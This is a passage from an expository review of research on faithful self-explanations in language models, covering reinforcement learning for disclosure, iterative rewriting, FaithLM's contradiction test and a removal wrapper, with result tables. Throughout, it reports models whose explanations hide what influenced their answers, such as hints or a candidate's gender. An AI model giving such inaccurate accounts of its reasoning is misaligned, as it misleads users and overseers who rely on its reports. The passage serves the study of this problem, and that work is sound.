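The researchers first used ordinary training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their answer. On new examples, the correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when these models wrote explanations, they often still said the word had not affected their decision, even when it had.

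Reinforcement learning got the models to mention what had influenced their answers. For random words, Phi-CCT, the correlation between mentions and changed answers, reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For hints about what a user or teacher believed, it reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. Scores on tasks outside the training data were as high as 0.691.

The models were much worse at applying what they had learned to a different kind of influence. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on random words. Training on hints didn't help it with random words, and neither kind of training helped Qwen with the other. A company therefore couldn't assume that a model trained to disclose hints would also disclose the influence of a studio's name or an applicant's gender.

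The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the inserted word, probably because a short explanation is less likely to mention it by mistake. Keyword lists are already short, so the same reward might suit them well, but the researchers did not test this.

It is unclear how much training changed the model's decisions. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered before training and kept those labels throughout. If "secretly" had changed the original model's answer, training still rewarded the model for mentioning the word, even if it no longer affected the answer. The final scores, however, use the trained model's own answers. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. They did not measure this drift, and they recommend rechecking each insertion's effect at every training step.

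### Rewriting the explanation

An approach that needs no training is to keep the answer fixed and have a model rewrite its explanation.

#### Using important words as feedback

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) had four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer a question, explain the answer, and then revise the explanation three times. Before each revision, the model received either its own written criticism or a list of the five most important words in the input. The words came from an attribution method or from the model's own ratings.

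The researchers scored the results with the Counterfactual Test, which counts an explanation as unfaithful if it omits an inserted word that changed the answer.

| Feedback | Unfaithful explanations |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8% |
| The model's own criticism | 47.6% |
| Five words that the model rated highest | 37.2% |
| Five words with the highest attention scores | 36.0% |
| Five words with the highest gradient scores | 36.3% |

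The model's own choice of words worked almost as well as the attribution methods. This is encouraging for keyword explanations because it suggests the words a model picks on request often include one that changed its answer.

The test is lenient, however, because it doesn't penalise explanations for mentioning words that had no effect. A model given five words from the question and asked to revise its explanation will probably mention more of the question. The explanations did get longer with each round, but those revised after written criticism were even longer and improved less. A control with five random words would show how much the choice of words mattered.

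The answer stays the same throughout, so any improvement must come from the explanation.

#### Using contradictions as a test

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, also keep the answer fixed, but they revise the explanation until it passes a test. An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), describes the steps:

1. A model answers a question, for example that the positive poles of two magnets cannot pull each other closer.
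2. A second model explains the answer, for example by stating that similar poles push each other away.
3. A language model writes the opposite of the explanation, that similar poles pull each other closer.
4. The first model answers the question again with the opposite statement in the prompt.
5. If the answer changes, the procedure accepts the explanation. If not, the second model sees its earlier attempts and their scores, and tries again.

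Unlike a deletion test, the method can test facts that don't appear in the question. In the experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained answers that two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, gave to questions about common sense, cause and effect, and long texts. After up to 20 rounds, the explanations scored much higher than those from a single request or from step-by-step reasoning. Because one model explained another's answers, these were not strictly self-explanations.

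Chuang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the score soundly measures faithfulness. But a model might change its answer only because it believes the new statement in the prompt. Tan and colleagues' test has a similar weakness. If someone added "the cast is dreadful and the ending is cold" to the Pixar review, most models would label it negative. The keywords "superb, warm" would then pass, and the procedure would stop before anyone considered "Pixar".

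Repeating the test makes this problem worse. The procedure searches for an explanation whose opposite changes the answer, and that explanation is then scored on the same test. The higher score shows that the explanation fits the test better, but not necessarily that it fits the original decision better. A deletion or insertion test of the finished explanations would be stronger evidence.

### Removing what the explanation leaves out

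Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, openly take the opposite approach and change the decision. They start from the problem that a model's explanation can leave out something that influenced its decision. In an example from earlier research, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it still preferred the woman in 70% of trials. None of its explanations gave gender as a reason.

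Luo and colleagues' remedy, the "removal wrapper", works as follows:

1. A helper model lists the separate pieces of information in the question, such as each candidate's age, gender and skills.
2. The main model answers the question and explains its answer.
3. The helper model identifies the information that the explanation does not give as a reason, and removes it from the question.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives this second answer and its explanation.

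If the first explanation left out gender and the helper model removed every trace of it, the second answer can't depend on gender. The method doesn't require access to the model's weights, and nobody has to suspect in advance that gender affects the answer.

#### Results with hints

The researchers first used multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options." They selected 100 questions for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B where the hint had changed the model's answer. Their main measure, causal concept faithfulness, is the correlation between how much each piece of information affects the answer and how often the model credits it in its explanations. They also used NSG and compared the wrapper with a prompt telling the model to ignore the user's opinion.

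| Measure and model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to ignore opinions | Removal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal concept faithfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
| Causal concept faithfulness, Gemma-4-12B | 0.335 | 0.574 | 0.924 |
| NSG, Qwen3.5-9B | −8.3% | −2.5% | 21.1% |
| NSG, Gemma-4-12B | −19.0% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

The improvement is large, but this is an easy case for the method because each prompt had only two parts, the question and a hint that the model didn't need. On a third measure, the share of influential hints that the explanation mentions, the wrapper scores 100% by design. It deletes every hint that the first explanation did not mention, so only mentioned hints can still affect the answer. The score therefore doesn't show that the model became more likely to mention the hints that influence it.

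#### Results with social biases

The second experiment used 100 questions about people who differ in a characteristic such as age, race or disability. In one question, a woman who uses a wheelchair and a woman with blonde hair are on a conference panel, and the model must say which knew the material. The researchers also tested "modular prompting", in which the model splits the question into smaller ones and answers each separately, and a combination of both methods. The table shows causal concept faithfulness.

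| Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to be faithful | Modular prompting | Removal wrapper | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

The differences are much smaller here, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The wrapper halved the number of hidden influences for Qwen3.5-27B, from 12 to 6, which is the clearest sign that it works as intended. It did not reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations credited different information on each run, so what the wrapper removed also varied.

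The wrapper also does nothing about stated reasons that had no influence. If a model lists "warm" but the word had no effect, "warm" stays in the text and may well appear in the next explanation. Modular prompting handles this better, so the researchers combined the two.

#### What the wrapper would do to a keyword list

In the film example, the model lists "superb, warm" and leaves out "Pixar" and "slow plot". The wrapper would shorten the review to something like "A film with a superb cast and a warm ending" and run the model on that. The model would almost certainly answer "positive" again, and this time the list would probably be a good account of the label. But the wrapper would also have removed the slow plot, the review's only criticism. When a short list leaves out more of the review, the model has less evidence for its second decision.

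Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose. An employer may want a hiring decision that cannot depend on the word "women's", although other details in the application could still reveal the applicant's gender. But the wrapper does not explain why the original system rejected an applicant, because its explanation is for a new decision about a different text.

Combining the wrapper with a source filter could also change the result. Suppose the model lists "superb, warm, studio's reputation". The helper model could recognise that "studio's reputation" refers to "Pixar" and keep that word in the review. If a source filter deleted the phrase first, the wrapper would remove "Pixar" too, and the model would make its second decision without the word that mattered most in its first.
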